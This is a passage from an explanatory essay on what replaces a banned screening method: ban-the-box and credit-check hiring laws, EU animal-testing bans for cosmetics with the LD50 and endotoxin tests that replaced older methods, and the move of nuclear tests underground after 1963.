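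Bartik and Nelson's *Deleting a Signal* (2025) found a larger effect, estimating that the bans cut the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, estimated a relative fall of 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7% to 15%. That version used state unemployment-insurance records and the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that interviews the same people several times. It compared workers in places, years and jobs that the bans covered with workers in those they did not.

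Bartik and Nelson also found that Black workers became more likely to lose their new jobs involuntarily. This suggests that employers chose less well without credit reports. If so, the reports contained some useful information, contrary to what critics had claimed, and the substitutes were cruder.

Some employers may have responded by advertising fewer jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, also by Cortes and colleagues, found that vacancies fell by 5.5% in covered occupations relative to exempt ones in the same county. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers. Hiring rates rose for people who already had jobs, perhaps because employers treated a current job as a sign of reliability.

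The harm to Black applicants is less certain than the change in advertisements. Ballance and colleagues cite a study by Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison which found that people who had trouble paying their bills got jobs faster after a ban. The study detected no effect on minority groups, but its sample may have been too small to show one. Its results are compatible with harm to Black applicants, because a ban can help people with bad credit and hurt Black applicants with good credit.

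### Falling back on the group average

Economists explain such results with a model of how an employer estimates an applicant's quality. The employer has an individual signal, such as a credit report, and a belief about the average quality of the applicant's group. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{estimate}=w\,y+(1-w)\,\mu_g,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

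Here $y$ is the quality that the signal indicates, and $\mu_g$ is the average quality in group $g$. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much true quality differs within the group, and $\tau^2$ measures the error in the signal. If the signal is precise, $\tau^2$ is small and $w$ is close to 1, so the group average hardly affects the estimate. If the law removes the signal and the employer has no other information about the applicant, $w$ becomes 0 and every member of the group gets the same estimate.

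Judging individuals by their group's average in this way is called statistical discrimination. An employer can do it without disliking anyone, but American law forbids it when the group is a race, even if the generalisation is accurate.

In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 40 people in group A and 10 in group B have a criminal record. The employer expects a worker without a record to be worth 10 units and a worker with one to be worth 4, and calls back anyone it expects to be worth at least 8.

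If the application form asks about records, the employer calls only applicants without a record. If the law removes the question, the employer can use only the group averages. Group A's average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is below 8, so nobody in that group gets a call. Group B's is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so everybody in that group does.

| Applicants | Called with the question | Called without it |
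|---|---|---|
| Group A, no record (60 people) | 60 | 0 |
| Group A, record (40 people) | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, no record (90 people) | 90 | 90 |
| Group B, record (10 people) | 0 | 10 |

The law was meant to help 50 people with records, but it helps only the 10 in group B. The 40 in group A are no better off, and 60 people without records lose their chance of an interview.

The result depends on how selective the employer can be. If workers are scarce and the employer accepts an expected value of 7.5, both groups pass, all 50 people with records gain a call, and nobody loses one. The result also depends on what the employer believes. If only 30 people in group A had records, their average would be 8.2 and they should all get calls, but an employer who wrongly believed the number was 40 would still reject them.

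### The experiment with fictitious applicants

"Ban the box" laws remove the question about convictions, usually answered by ticking a box, from job application forms. Unlike the bans on credit checks, they usually only delay the employer's inquiry. In New Jersey, employers may check records after the first interview, and in New York City, after a conditional job offer. Supporters hope that employers who have already met an applicant will find it harder to reject them over an old conviction. But interviews cost money, so employers have a reason to guess in advance who will fail the later check.

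*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2018) tested whether employers who can't ask about criminal records use race to guess who has one. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's ban-the-box law took effect in 2015. They gave each applicant a distinctively Black or distinctively white name and randomly assigned some a felony conviction. Because they wrote the applications, nothing else about the applicants differed systematically by race.

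Many employers had never asked about criminal records, so the law did not affect their application forms, and Agan and Starr used them as the comparison group. They measured how much the gap between white and Black callback rates changed at companies that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change at companies that had never asked. This is a difference-in-differences with one more subtraction, because the outcome is itself a gap between two groups.

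Before the bans on criminal-record questions, employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Each applicant with a record had a single low-level, nonviolent felony conviction about two years old (Agan and Starr, 2017). White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more after them.

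Agan (2018) shows the callback rates behind this result in slides for a talk:

| Applicant | Before, with a record | Before, without a record | After, record not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

People with records did gain at this stage, by about 6 percentage points for white applicants and about 2 for Black applicants. Among applicants without records, Black applicants lost about 3 points and white applicants lost nothing. These are before-and-after changes that don't use the comparison group.

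Whether Black applicants lost on average depends on how many of them have a record. If the share is $x$, their average callback rate was $13.4-5.4x$ per cent before the law and 10.3% after it, so the average fell if $x$ was below about 57%. Agan and Starr's earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), cites an estimate that 25% of the Black population has a felony conviction. At that share, the average would have fallen from about 12% to 10.3%. The share among young men who apply for entry-level jobs may be different, but it would have to be more than twice as high for the average not to fall.

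The same rough calculation suggests that employers treated Black applicants as if well over half had a record, and white applicants as if none did. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race. Employers' guesses based on race were therefore crude as well as illegal.

Employers seem to have ignored lawful alternatives. Agan and Starr also varied whether an applicant had a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma, and whether he had spent a year out of work. Either might be a sign of time in prison, but neither significantly changed the callback rate. After the credit-check bans, by contrast, employers openly asked for more education and experience. A racial preference is harder to detect than a degree requirement in an advertisement, because detecting it requires comparing an employer's decisions on many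 similar applicants.

The experiment covered only young men applying for entry-level jobs in two neighbouring places. Because the applicants were fictitious and could not attend interviews, it also could not show whom employers would eventually hire. Employers might reject more people with records later, or might hire some after meeting them, as supporters of the laws hope.

### The dispute over employment

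Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, used the Current Population Survey from 2004 to 2014 to compare changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes elsewhere. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to include people recently released from prison.

After a ban on criminal-record questions took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among young Black men without a degree, a relative fall of 5.1%. Among similar Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, or 2.9%, but that result was only marginally statistically significant. Earlier trends did not explain either fall.

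Several details fit statistical discrimination. The losses were larger when national unemployment was high, as in the invented example, where an employer can reject a whole group only if it has plenty of applicants. They were smaller where Black or Hispanic people made up more of the population. Older Black men without a degree, who are less likely to have left prison recently, became more likely to have a job. The result therefore concerns one group of Black men, and a study of all Black men could find no loss or even a gain.

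Later studies have made the fall in employment look much less certain. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. Correcting the errors hardly changed the estimates from the Current Population Survey, but it left no detectable effect in the American Community Survey, where Doleac and Hansen had reported a smaller negative effect. The estimates from the two surveys now differ by more than chance would readily explain. If the laws had reduced young Black men's employment so much, both surveys should show it.

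Doleac and Hansen trust the Current Population Survey more because the American Community Survey's employment questions changed in 2008, and its documentation includes a warning against comparing earlier and later years. This is a reason to discount the American Community Survey result, but that result still does not support their finding.

Kaestner and Wang's *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024) found no systematic link between the laws and employment among men with little education, young or old, across racial and ethnic groups. They separated laws by the employers covered and followed them to 2019, by which time more applied to private firms. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they note one exception, a 4% fall in employment for less-educated Hispanic men aged 25 to 34 under laws that cover all state and local public employees. With so many combinations of laws and groups, one such result could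 easily arise by chance.

Kaestner and Wang suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. The second explanation fits poorly with the large penalty that Agan and Starr measured at companies that asked about records. But most employers in their sample did not ask even before the laws. An applicant who lost a callback at one company could still get a job at another, so the field experiment's callback results can be accurate even if total employment barely changed.

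Some indirect evidence suggests that the laws helped people with records find work. Shoag and Veuger, as described by Doleac and Hansen, compared neighbourhoods with high and low rates of violent crime, using residents of the high-crime neighbourhoods as a stand-in for people with records. After a law took effect, employment rose in the high-crime neighbourhoods relative to the others. Doleac and Hansen object that the comparison does not control for residents' characteristics, which may have changed over time, for example if better-qualified people moved in.

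Rose, in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, used administrative records to follow people with actual convictions rather than relying on a stand-in. Three years after a first conviction, their earnings were about 30% lower than three years before it. People charged but not convicted saw no such drop, so a law that effectively hid convictions could have raised earnings substantially. Yet Rose found that Seattle's 2013 law had a negligible effect on the employment and earnings of people with convictions. One possible reason is that employers checked later and rejected the same people. Another is that people with records mostly apply to employers who don't mind.

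The evidence is strongest for the first stage of hiring. Employers who could no longer ask about criminal records called back fewer Black applicants without records and more white applicants with records. The evidence is weaker that young Black men ended up with fewer jobs, or that people with records ended up with more.

### Who is responsible for the substitute

*Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, argues that critics blame the reform instead of the underlying problem, discrimination by employers. On this view, employers who reject Black applicants because they cannot see applicants' criminal records are breaking civil-rights law, and the remedy is to enforce that law.

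This point about blame is fair, and it gives legislators a reason to pair such a ban with enforcement, but it does not help an applicant whom nobody calls. Agan and Starr note that the prohibition is notoriously hard to enforce. It took thousands of matched applications to reveal the pattern, and a single rejected applicant cannot see it.

Studies of the reverse change, where employers gain information, suggest that the problem is not limited to these laws. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains for less-skilled Black men. Men who did not use drugs could prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race, though many people had expected the tests to hurt them. Autor and Scarborough studied a national company that introduced personality tests on which minority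 applicants scored lower on average. The company hired more productive workers, and the racial mix of its staff did not change.

Hiding information can also help the intended group. Ballance and colleagues cite research by Goldin and Rouse, which found that orchestras hired more women when musicians auditioned behind a screen. The screen hid each musician's sex, but the judges could still hear the playing. Ban-the-box laws do the opposite, hiding a fact about the individual while leaving the employer with a name that suggests a race.

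## Animal tests of cosmetics, chemicals and injectable drugs

Unlike an employer who loses a screening question, a company that sells a chemical usually can't resort to guessing, because regulators want data. For decades, most of that data came from animals. Toxicologists dose rats, mice or rabbits and look for one kind of harm at a time, such as irritated eyes, an allergy, death from a single large dose, or damage to organs or offspring after weeks of smaller doses. Tests on live animals are called *in vivo*, and tests on cells or tissue in a dish are called *in vitro*.

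Three attempts to move away from animal tests had very different results. The European Union banned animal tests for cosmetics, but some continued under another law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets common test methods, withdrew a notoriously lethal test after adopting gentler ones. Drug makers largely stopped injecting rabbits to detect contamination and began bleeding horseshoe crabs instead.

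### The European ban on testing cosmetics

The EU banned animal testing of cosmetics in stages. The ban covered finished products in 2004. In March 2009 it extended to tests of ingredients for skin and eye irritation, genetic damage and acute toxicity (poisoning by a single dose). In March 2013 it extended to tests for all other effects on human health, including allergy, long-term toxicity and harm to reproduction. These dates applied whether or not anyone had found replacement tests.

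The law also bars companies from moving animal tests of ingredients to another country and then relying on the results to show that a product is safe for European consumers. They have to use animal studies from before the ban, in vitro tests, or inference. Methods of inference include read-across, which predicts a chemical's effects from data on similar chemicals, and computer models that relate a chemical's structure to its biological activity.

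But the ban covers only tests done for cosmetics. Most cosmetic ingredients are also used in other products, such as detergents or medicines, and a company may still test them on animals for those uses. Even an ingredient with no other use comes under REACH, the EU's general chemicals law of 2006. Anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with ECHA and submit safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages. REACH allows new animal tests only as a last resort, but for some effects a company may have no other way to supply the data.

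### Tests that continued under chemicals law

Knight, Rovida and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU*, counted these tests. In December 2020 they searched ECHA's public database and found 3,206 registration files that listed a cosmetic use. They kept only the 419 files, covering 413 substances, that listed no other use, so that any animal tests were unlikely to have been done for another industry. They went through each file by hand and noted the date of every study.

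Researchers found that companies had run 104 animal tests for effects on human health on 63 substances after the relevant ban took effect. REACH was the confirmed or likely reason for 88 of the tests. The rest had other purposes, such as meeting Chinese rules.

| Effect tested | Tests after the ban, probably for REACH | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity, by mouth or through the skin | 41 | No validated in vitro test |
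| Long-term, reproductive and developmental toxicity | 17 | No alternative except read-across |
| Skin allergy | 15 | Substance often unsuited to the in vitro tests |
| Skin and eye irritation | 14 | In vitro result often inconclusive |
| Genetic damage | 1 | In vitro result positive |

Companies directly confirmed the purpose of only 22 of the 88 tests. Knight and colleagues inferred the purpose of the rest, mainly from timing. The tests cluster around the REACH registration deadlines of 2010, 2013 and 2018, and many follow the order that REACH guidance recommends, with in vitro tests first. The researchers could not rule out that companies had done about a quarter of the 104 tests for foreign regulators. Two of the six researchers worked for cosmetics and chemicals companies, which have an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the files.

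The count is probably too low for cosmetic ingredients as a whole, because it leaves out every ingredient with a second use. It also leaves out 26 tests on fish after 2009, because the cosmetics ban does not apply to tests for environmental harm. The official statistics cannot be used to correct the count, because they list REACH tests on cosmetic ingredients under industrial chemicals instead of cosmetics.

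Some of the tests look avoidable. Companies tested 36 substances for acute toxicity by mouth, and only 5 were toxic enough to need a hazard label. ECHA's guidance allows a company to combine a cell test with a computer prediction to show that a substance needs no label, and Knight and colleagues think this might have been enough in most of these cases. No company tried this, and none gave a reason in the files. Two of the 36 carry a label for severe skin burns, and REACH does not generally require an oral test of a substance known to be corrosive to skin.

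These 88 tests are relocation in the sense that a restricted method continued under another law, but the cosmetics ban did not cause them, since REACH would have required the same data without it. The ban may have changed the timing of a few, because a company that had tested an ingredient for cosmetics could have submitted the same results to ECHA. The rest are tests that the ban failed to prevent.

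### How one law can require what another forbids

Symrise, a German ingredient supplier, challenged the arrangement in court. It imports homosalate, an ingredient used only in sunscreen. In March 2018 ECHA told the company to conduct three animal studies, covering toxicity over 90 days and effects on the developing fetus and on reproduction. ECHA made a similar demand for a second sunscreen ingredient.

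Symrise pointed out that REACH applies "without prejudice" to the cosmetics law's rules on animal testing. It also argued that the studies would add nothing, because consumers rub sunscreen on their skin repeatedly, while factory workers wear protective equipment and try to avoid contact with homosalate. If the EU's scientific committee had found homosalate safe for consumers, Symrise argued, it should be safe for workers too.

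The EU General Court rejected these arguments on 22 November 2023 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2023). The cosmetics law prohibits animal tests done "in order to meet the requirements" of that law. The court read this as covering only tests that a company relies on in the safety report for a cosmetic product. The ban therefore does not cover a test done to register a chemical under REACH, even if the chemical is used only in cosmetics.

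The court also held that the two laws protect different people. The cosmetics law covers users of the finished product, including professionals such as hairdressers, while REACH covers exposure throughout a chemical's life, including in the factory. ECHA explains that industrial workers may handle an ingredient more often, in larger quantities and at higher concentrations than any consumer. A company can avoid some of the tests by proving that exposure is absent or negligible at every stage, but Symrise had not submitted such a case.

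The court dismissed the challenge over the other ingredient, 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, in a second judgment on the same day. Symrise said it appreciated the clarity, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023). There is no known appeal to the EU's highest court.

The decision settles the legal question, but it does not establish that the studies would provide much information about the risk to workers that the consumer assessment had missed. The company may not rely on a new animal study to show that its sunscreen is safe for consumers, but if the study finds a danger that contradicts the existing safety report, the sunscreen may have to leave the market. ECHA's Board of Appeal had accepted this consequence. In terms of the earlier formula, the relocated test harms animals as much as before, but its findings lose part of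 their value.

Animal-protection groups also objected to the effect on labels. PETA told the court that a company could claim not to have tested a product on animals even when one of its ingredients had been through a full set of animal tests.

### The lethal-dose test

The LD50 is the dose that kills half of a group of animals. The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced it in 1927 to compare batches of powerful medicines such as digitalis, which varied so much in strength that a careless dose could kill a patient. Regulators later adopted it as a routine measure for many kinds of chemicals, most of which people don't take in measured doses.

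In the classical test, the toxicologist divides animals into groups, gives each group a different dose, and counts the deaths over 14 days. Animals differ in sensitivity, so the share that dies rises gradually with the dose. A common model is

$$P(d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_{10} d-\log_{10}\mathrm{LD}_{50}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $P(d)$ is the chance that dose $d$ kills an animal, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ measures how much the animals differ. The toxicologist fits this curve to the deaths and reads off the dose at which $P$ is one half. A precise answer needs many animals, and early tests sometimes used 100 or more.

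For most chemicals, however, regulators only need to know which hazard class a substance belongs to. The usual boundaries are 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a test that places the LD50 between two of them is good enough. That takes far fewer animals. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the toxicologist gives three animals a dose about three times the LD50. Each has an 84% chance of dying, and the chance that at least two of the three die is

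$$3(0.84)^2(0.16)+(0.84)^3\approx 0.93.$$

So three animals are enough to show, about 93% of the time, that the dose is above the LD50. A wrong answer is more likely when the dose is close to the LD50, but then the substance is near the boundary between two classes anyway.

The OECD adopted three procedures that use this reasoning in different ways:

| Procedure | First adopted | How it works | Usual number of animals |
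|---|---|---|---|
| Classical LD50 | 1981 | Groups at three or more doses, with a count of deaths | At least 30, cut to 20 in 1987 |
| Fixed dose | 1992 | Looks for clear signs of poisoning at set doses, so that death is not the aim | 5 to 7 |
| Acute toxic class | 1996 | Three animals per step, with deaths deciding the next dose | 6 to 12 |
| Up-and-down | 1998 | One animal at a time, with a lower dose after a death and a higher one after a survival | 6 to 9 |

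The up-and-down procedure still estimates the LD50 itself. The other two mainly give a range, but the lost precision hardly matters for assigning a hazard class. All three can still kill animals or make them very ill. The fixed-dose procedure is the gentlest because the toxicologist can stop at the first clear signs of poisoning.

The old and new methods coexisted for about a decade. The OECD revised the three new procedures in 2001 to fit an international system of hazard classes, and deleted the guideline for the classical test in December 2002. By then each replacement had been validated, and regulators could still get the information they needed. OECD countries have agreed to accept each other's data if a laboratory follows an OECD guideline, so a company can run a test once and use the results in many markets. If the OECD had withdrawn the classical test in 1990, companies would have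 lost that guarantee with nothing to replace it, and some would probably have repeated the test for one country after another.

The cosmetics files include 36 oral tests that companies probably ran for REACH after the ban. Of these, 31 used the acute toxic class method and 5 used the fixed-dose procedure. At the usual number of animals per test, they would have used roughly 210 to 410 animals in total. The 1987 version of the classical test would have needed at least 720, so the replacement methods spared animals even where the ban did not apply.

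### From rabbits to horseshoe crabs

An injected drug can cause a dangerous fever even if it is sterile. The most common cause is endotoxin, a substance in the outer wall of certain bacteria that remains after ordinary sterilisation kills them. From the 1940s, drug makers checked for such contaminants by injecting rabbits with a sample of each batch, because rabbits react to endotoxin much as people do.

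The standard American version starts with three rabbits. The technician injects the drug into a vein in the ear and records each animal's temperature for three hours. If none warms by 0.5 °C or more, the batch passes. Otherwise the technician tests five more rabbits. The batch then passes only if no more than three of the eight warm by that much and the rises of all eight add up to no more than 3.3 °C. Most of the rabbits survive and laboratories use them again, so the harm is mainly repeated restraint, injection and sometimes fever.

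In the 1950s Frederik Bang, an American pathologist, noticed that the blood of the Atlantic horseshoe crab clots when it is exposed to certain bacteria. He and Jack Levin later made an extract of the crab's blood cells, known as LAL, that clots in a test tube if endotoxin is present. LAL is faster, cheaper and more sensitive than the rabbit test, and it gives a measurement rather than only a pass or a fail. American regulators began to accept it in place of the rabbit test in the late 1970s.

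Drug makers had good commercial reasons to switch once regulators let them, and no ban forced them to, so the change is a substitution effect only in a loose sense. It belongs here because the new method affected the animals that supplied it.

Companies collect live crabs from the American east coast, take up to about a third of their blood, and return most of them to the sea. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which manages the catch, assumes that 15% of the bled crabs die. Estimates from individual studies range from a few per cent to about 30%, depending on the crabs' sex, how long they spend out of water and how roughly people handle them. In recent years the industry has collected around a million crabs a year, which would mean about 150,000 deaths a year at the commission's rate and 300,000 at the highest estimate. Surviving crabs may move less and spawn less often.

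Whether this is worse than the rabbit test depends on how one compares the two species. A rabbit almost certainly suffers more from a fever than a crab does from being bled, if a crab suffers at all, but far more crabs die. Migrating shorebirds, including the threatened red knot, eat the eggs of these wild crabs, so killing the crabs can harm the birds too. Fishermen also kill hundreds of thousands of the crabs a year for bait.

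The crab test (LAL) detects endotoxin but misses other fever-causing substances that a rabbit would react to. It can also fail with drugs that interfere with the clotting reaction, and sugars from fungi can cause a false positive. LAL is the better test for a drug whose main risk is endotoxin, but the rabbit test is better for some vaccines and biological products.

Newer methods use neither animal. In the 1990s researchers in Singapore copied the crab gene for Factor C, the protein that first responds to endotoxin. Cultured cells can now make the protein, and a test that uses it has been sold since 2003. The monocyte activation test instead exposes human white blood cells to the drug and measures the signals that would cause a fever in a patient. It can detect fever-causing substances that LAL misses.

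Pharmacopoeias, the official drug standards, have taken much longer to change. The European Pharmacopoeia has included a recombinant Factor C method since January 2021, and none of its texts has required the rabbit test since July 2025. Makers have to choose a suitable method that does not use rabbits, such as the monocyte test. In the United States, a new chapter of the pharmacopoeia has allowed recombinant reagents since May 2025. Before then, a company had to show that a recombinant reagent worked as well as LAL before using it. The chapter does not require the new reagents, so a maker with a working LAL test has little reason to bear the cost of changing it. The US pharmacopoeia also kept its rabbit test when it added the chapter.

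The American standard did not include the crab-free test until more than twenty years after the first commercial version became available. Crabs kept dying during that time because regulators had not yet made the new test as easy to use as the crab-based one, which was itself a substitute for an earlier test.

### Whether bans make products less safe

Anyone who stops a safety test has to consider the dangers it would have found. NC3Rs, the British national centre that promotes alternatives to animal research, maintains that historic safety information and non-animal methods have protected cosmetics users for over a decade. This is a reasonable position rather than a measured result. People soon notice rashes and burns, but a small rise in infertility or cancer could go unnoticed for years and be hard to trace to a face cream.

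Safety assessments of cosmetics ingredients rely heavily on historic animal data. Knight and colleagues counted 2,180 animal studies in the files on cosmetics-only ingredients, some from as early as the 1930s, and about 88% of them predate 2009. Read-across also depends on past tests, because someone must already have tested the similar chemical. The cosmetics industry can therefore manage without new animal tests more easily than its record suggests, as long as it uses familiar ingredients or close relatives of them, but doing so is harder with a truly new molecule.

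In vitro methods perform best where the biology is simple and well understood, and skin allergy is the strongest example. A single in vitro test is not reliable enough, so toxicologists combine tests for successive steps in the allergic reaction, starting with whether the chemical binds to proteins. The combinations covered by rules the OECD adopted in 2021 matched the available human data better than the standard mouse test, which wrongly flagged many harmless substances as allergens. The human data covered fewer than a hundred chemicals, few of them harmless, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

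Agreement with an animal test is a poor measure of accuracy because animal tests can mispredict how people will react. One company in the study by Knight and colleagues tested a detergent on guinea pigs because the mouse test is known to give false alarms for such substances. The guinea-pig test uses more animals and causes them more pain than the mouse test.

But in vitro tests can also miss harmful effects. One company tested an ingredient on tissue and got a score well below the threshold for serious eye damage. The rules at the time still required an animal test to settle the classification, and its result was unexpectedly severe. The company then doubted its in vitro result for skin irritation as well and ordered another animal test. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but critics of the ban have this kind of error in mind.

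Some of the skin-allergy tests were done on animals because the substance dissolved too poorly in water for in vitro methods to work. In other cases, the substance had tested positive in vitro, but the company still had to use mice because EU labelling rules accepted only an animal test to distinguish strong allergens from weaker ones.

Long-term and reproductive toxicity remain the hardest effects to test without animals. A rat given a chemical for 90 days absorbs it, breaks it down and passes the products through every organ, any of which may fail. A reproductive study also involves hormones, pregnancy and the growth of the young. No cell culture reproduces all of these processes. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) acknowledges that replacing these tests is highly challenging and that non-animal methods give different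 information from animal tests. Regulators will have to use several partial results to decide whether people are adequately protected, rather than look for one test that gives the same information as the animal study.

Read-across is the main option in the meantime, and 34% to 39% of the entries for these effects in the cosmetics files use it. It relies on the fact that chemicals with similar structures often share hazards, which also made the problems with bisphenol S predictable. But small differences in structure sometimes matter a great deal. ECHA has also rejected some companies' non-animal methods as insufficient and required new animal tests, according to Knight and colleagues.

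### Whether the deadline produced new methods

Supporters answer the safety objection by arguing that the alternative methods would not exist without the ban. In their view, companies had little reason to pay for alternatives while animal tests were legal and familiar, and a fixed date gave them a reason.

The EU had earlier set a less firm deadline. In 1993 it scheduled a ban on testing cosmetic ingredients for 1998, but allowed a delay if alternatives were not ready. It postponed the ban to 2000 and then to 2002, before adopting a version that did not allow delays. The dates when the OECD adopted its first non-animal guidelines give a rough test of what the firm deadline achieved. The last column shows how much animal testing of the cosmetics-only ingredients changed after 2009, according to Knight and colleagues.

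| Effect | EU ban | First OECD non-animal guideline | Change in animal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic damage | 2009 | 1983 | About −90% |
| Eye irritation | 2009 | 2009 | About −90% |
| Skin irritation | 2009 | 2010 | About −90% |
| Acute toxicity | 2009 | None | −51% |
| Long-term toxicity | 2013 | None | −51% |
| Developmental toxicity | 2013 | None | −60% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 2013 | None | +4% |

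The tests for genetic damage are far older than the deadline, so the deadline cannot explain them. The irritation tests fit the claim much better. European validators approved the main skin-irritation test in 2007, after the law passed but before the deadline, and the OECD adopted it in 2010. The OECD's first guidelines for eye irritation, which use eyes from slaughtered cattle and chickens, came six months after the ban. At first these tests could identify only the worst irritants, so some companies still had to use rabbits in 2011 and 2012.

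Replacing animal tests for skin allergy took longer. The ban took effect in 2013, and the OECD adopted the first in vitro tests in 2015. In 2011, experts working for the Commission had predicted that a full replacement would take until 2017 to 2019, and they could give no date for long-term or reproductive toxicity. The OECD's rules for combining the allergy tests came in 2021, so the deadline seems not to have made the science faster than the experts expected.

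The dates are therefore consistent with a modest effect, in which the ban sped up methods that were already nearly ready and did little for the rest. They cannot prove even that, because REACH also gave the whole chemicals industry a reason to want cheaper tests from 2006, and the EU has spent close to €1.5 billion on alternatives over two decades, according to the Commission. Nobody can observe how quickly the same methods would have arrived with that funding but without the ban.

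The last column of the table is better evidence about what reduces animal testing. All of these ingredients came under the same cosmetics ban, but animal testing declined much more steeply where an in vitro method existed. It also declined where none existed, partly because REACH does not require every test for every substance. For example, companies need a developmental study only above 100 tonnes a year, and most cosmetic ingredients fall below that. A 2016 change to REACH also suggests that in vitro methods reduce animal testing. It required companies to use these methods for skin and eye irritation unless this was technically impossible, and Knight and colleagues found no animal tests for irritation after June of that year.

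The Commission's plan of June 2026 is closer to this pattern than to that of the cosmetics ban. It grew out of a citizens' initiative that collected more than 1.2 million signatures, and it covers 15 areas of law, including REACH, pesticides and most medicines made from chemicals. The Commission admits that progress has been too slow. Companies and laboratories used over 15 million animals for regulatory tests in the EU from 2015 to 2023, almost 40% of them to assess the safety of chemicals. The plan's central condition is that a non-animal method must protect people and the environment as effectively as the method it replaces.

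The plan does not bind companies. Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?* explains that new duties will arise only when the EU changes the underlying laws, and that the Commission has promised to adopt or propose the short-term changes by the end of 2029. A conference to review progress is due by the same year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils roadmap to eliminate animal tests in chemical safety rules*. Until the laws change, ECHA can still order animal studies of ingredients used only in cosmetics. The plan does not cover vaccines or other biological medicines, so their makers can stop using rabbits and crabs only if the pharmacopoeias allow it.

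## Nuclear weapons tests: from the atmosphere to underground to simulation

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first restricted nuclear tests in 1963, when they agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. They deliberately left underground tests lawful and continued them, whereas animal tests of cosmetic ingredients continued because another law still required them. In the 1990s the major nuclear powers stopped nuclear explosions altogether, and the United States paid for a large programme of simulations and experiments to replace them.

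Governments have published lists of their nuclear tests, so we have far better counts of them than of AI tests. Most of what weapon designers learned is secret, so it is harder to judge how informative each substitute was.

### What the explosions were for

In a modern nuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. The energy from this first stage sets off a more powerful second stage. A test explosion showed whether the sequence worked and how much energy it released. Scientists measure this energy, called the yield, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons.

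The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, some of which set off several devices at once, for a total of 1,149 explosions. It classes 890 of the explosions as weapons-related, meaning that scientists wanted data on the device itself, usually for a new design. Another 100 measured the effects on military equipment. In 1946, for example, the military exposed ships to an underwater explosion at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

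Another 88 were safety experiments, which checked whether an accident, such as a fire that ignites the chemical explosives, could cause a nuclear explosion. Many had little or no nuclear yield, but some scattered plutonium over the ground. The remaining 71 were joint tests with Britain, trials of nuclear explosives for peaceful uses, and research on detecting other countries' tests.

The list has no separate category for checking that weapons already in service still worked. Designers exploded some of these weapons, but even before explosive testing ended in 1992, the laboratories looked for ageing mainly by taking sample weapons apart and testing their components. The end of explosive testing therefore removed a smaller share of the evidence about reliability than of the evidence about new designs.

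### Test counts before and after 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 took effect that October. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which updates a table from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, gives the yearly counts. Its "above ground" columns include a few underwater tests.

| Period | US, above ground | US, underground | Soviet, above ground | Soviet, underground |
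|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| Ten years, 1953–62 | 180 | 88 | 216 | 2 |
| Ten years, 1964–73 | 0 | 389 | 0 | 174 |

In the ten years after the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted 563 tests, compared with 486 in the ten years up to 1962. The American total rose and the Soviet total fell somewhat.

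Comparing single years is misleading because governments hurried to test before each restriction. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested heavily in 1958, before a moratorium that lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The American count was high in 1962 partly because a ban was expected, so a comparison with that year alone would overstate how much the treaty reduced testing.

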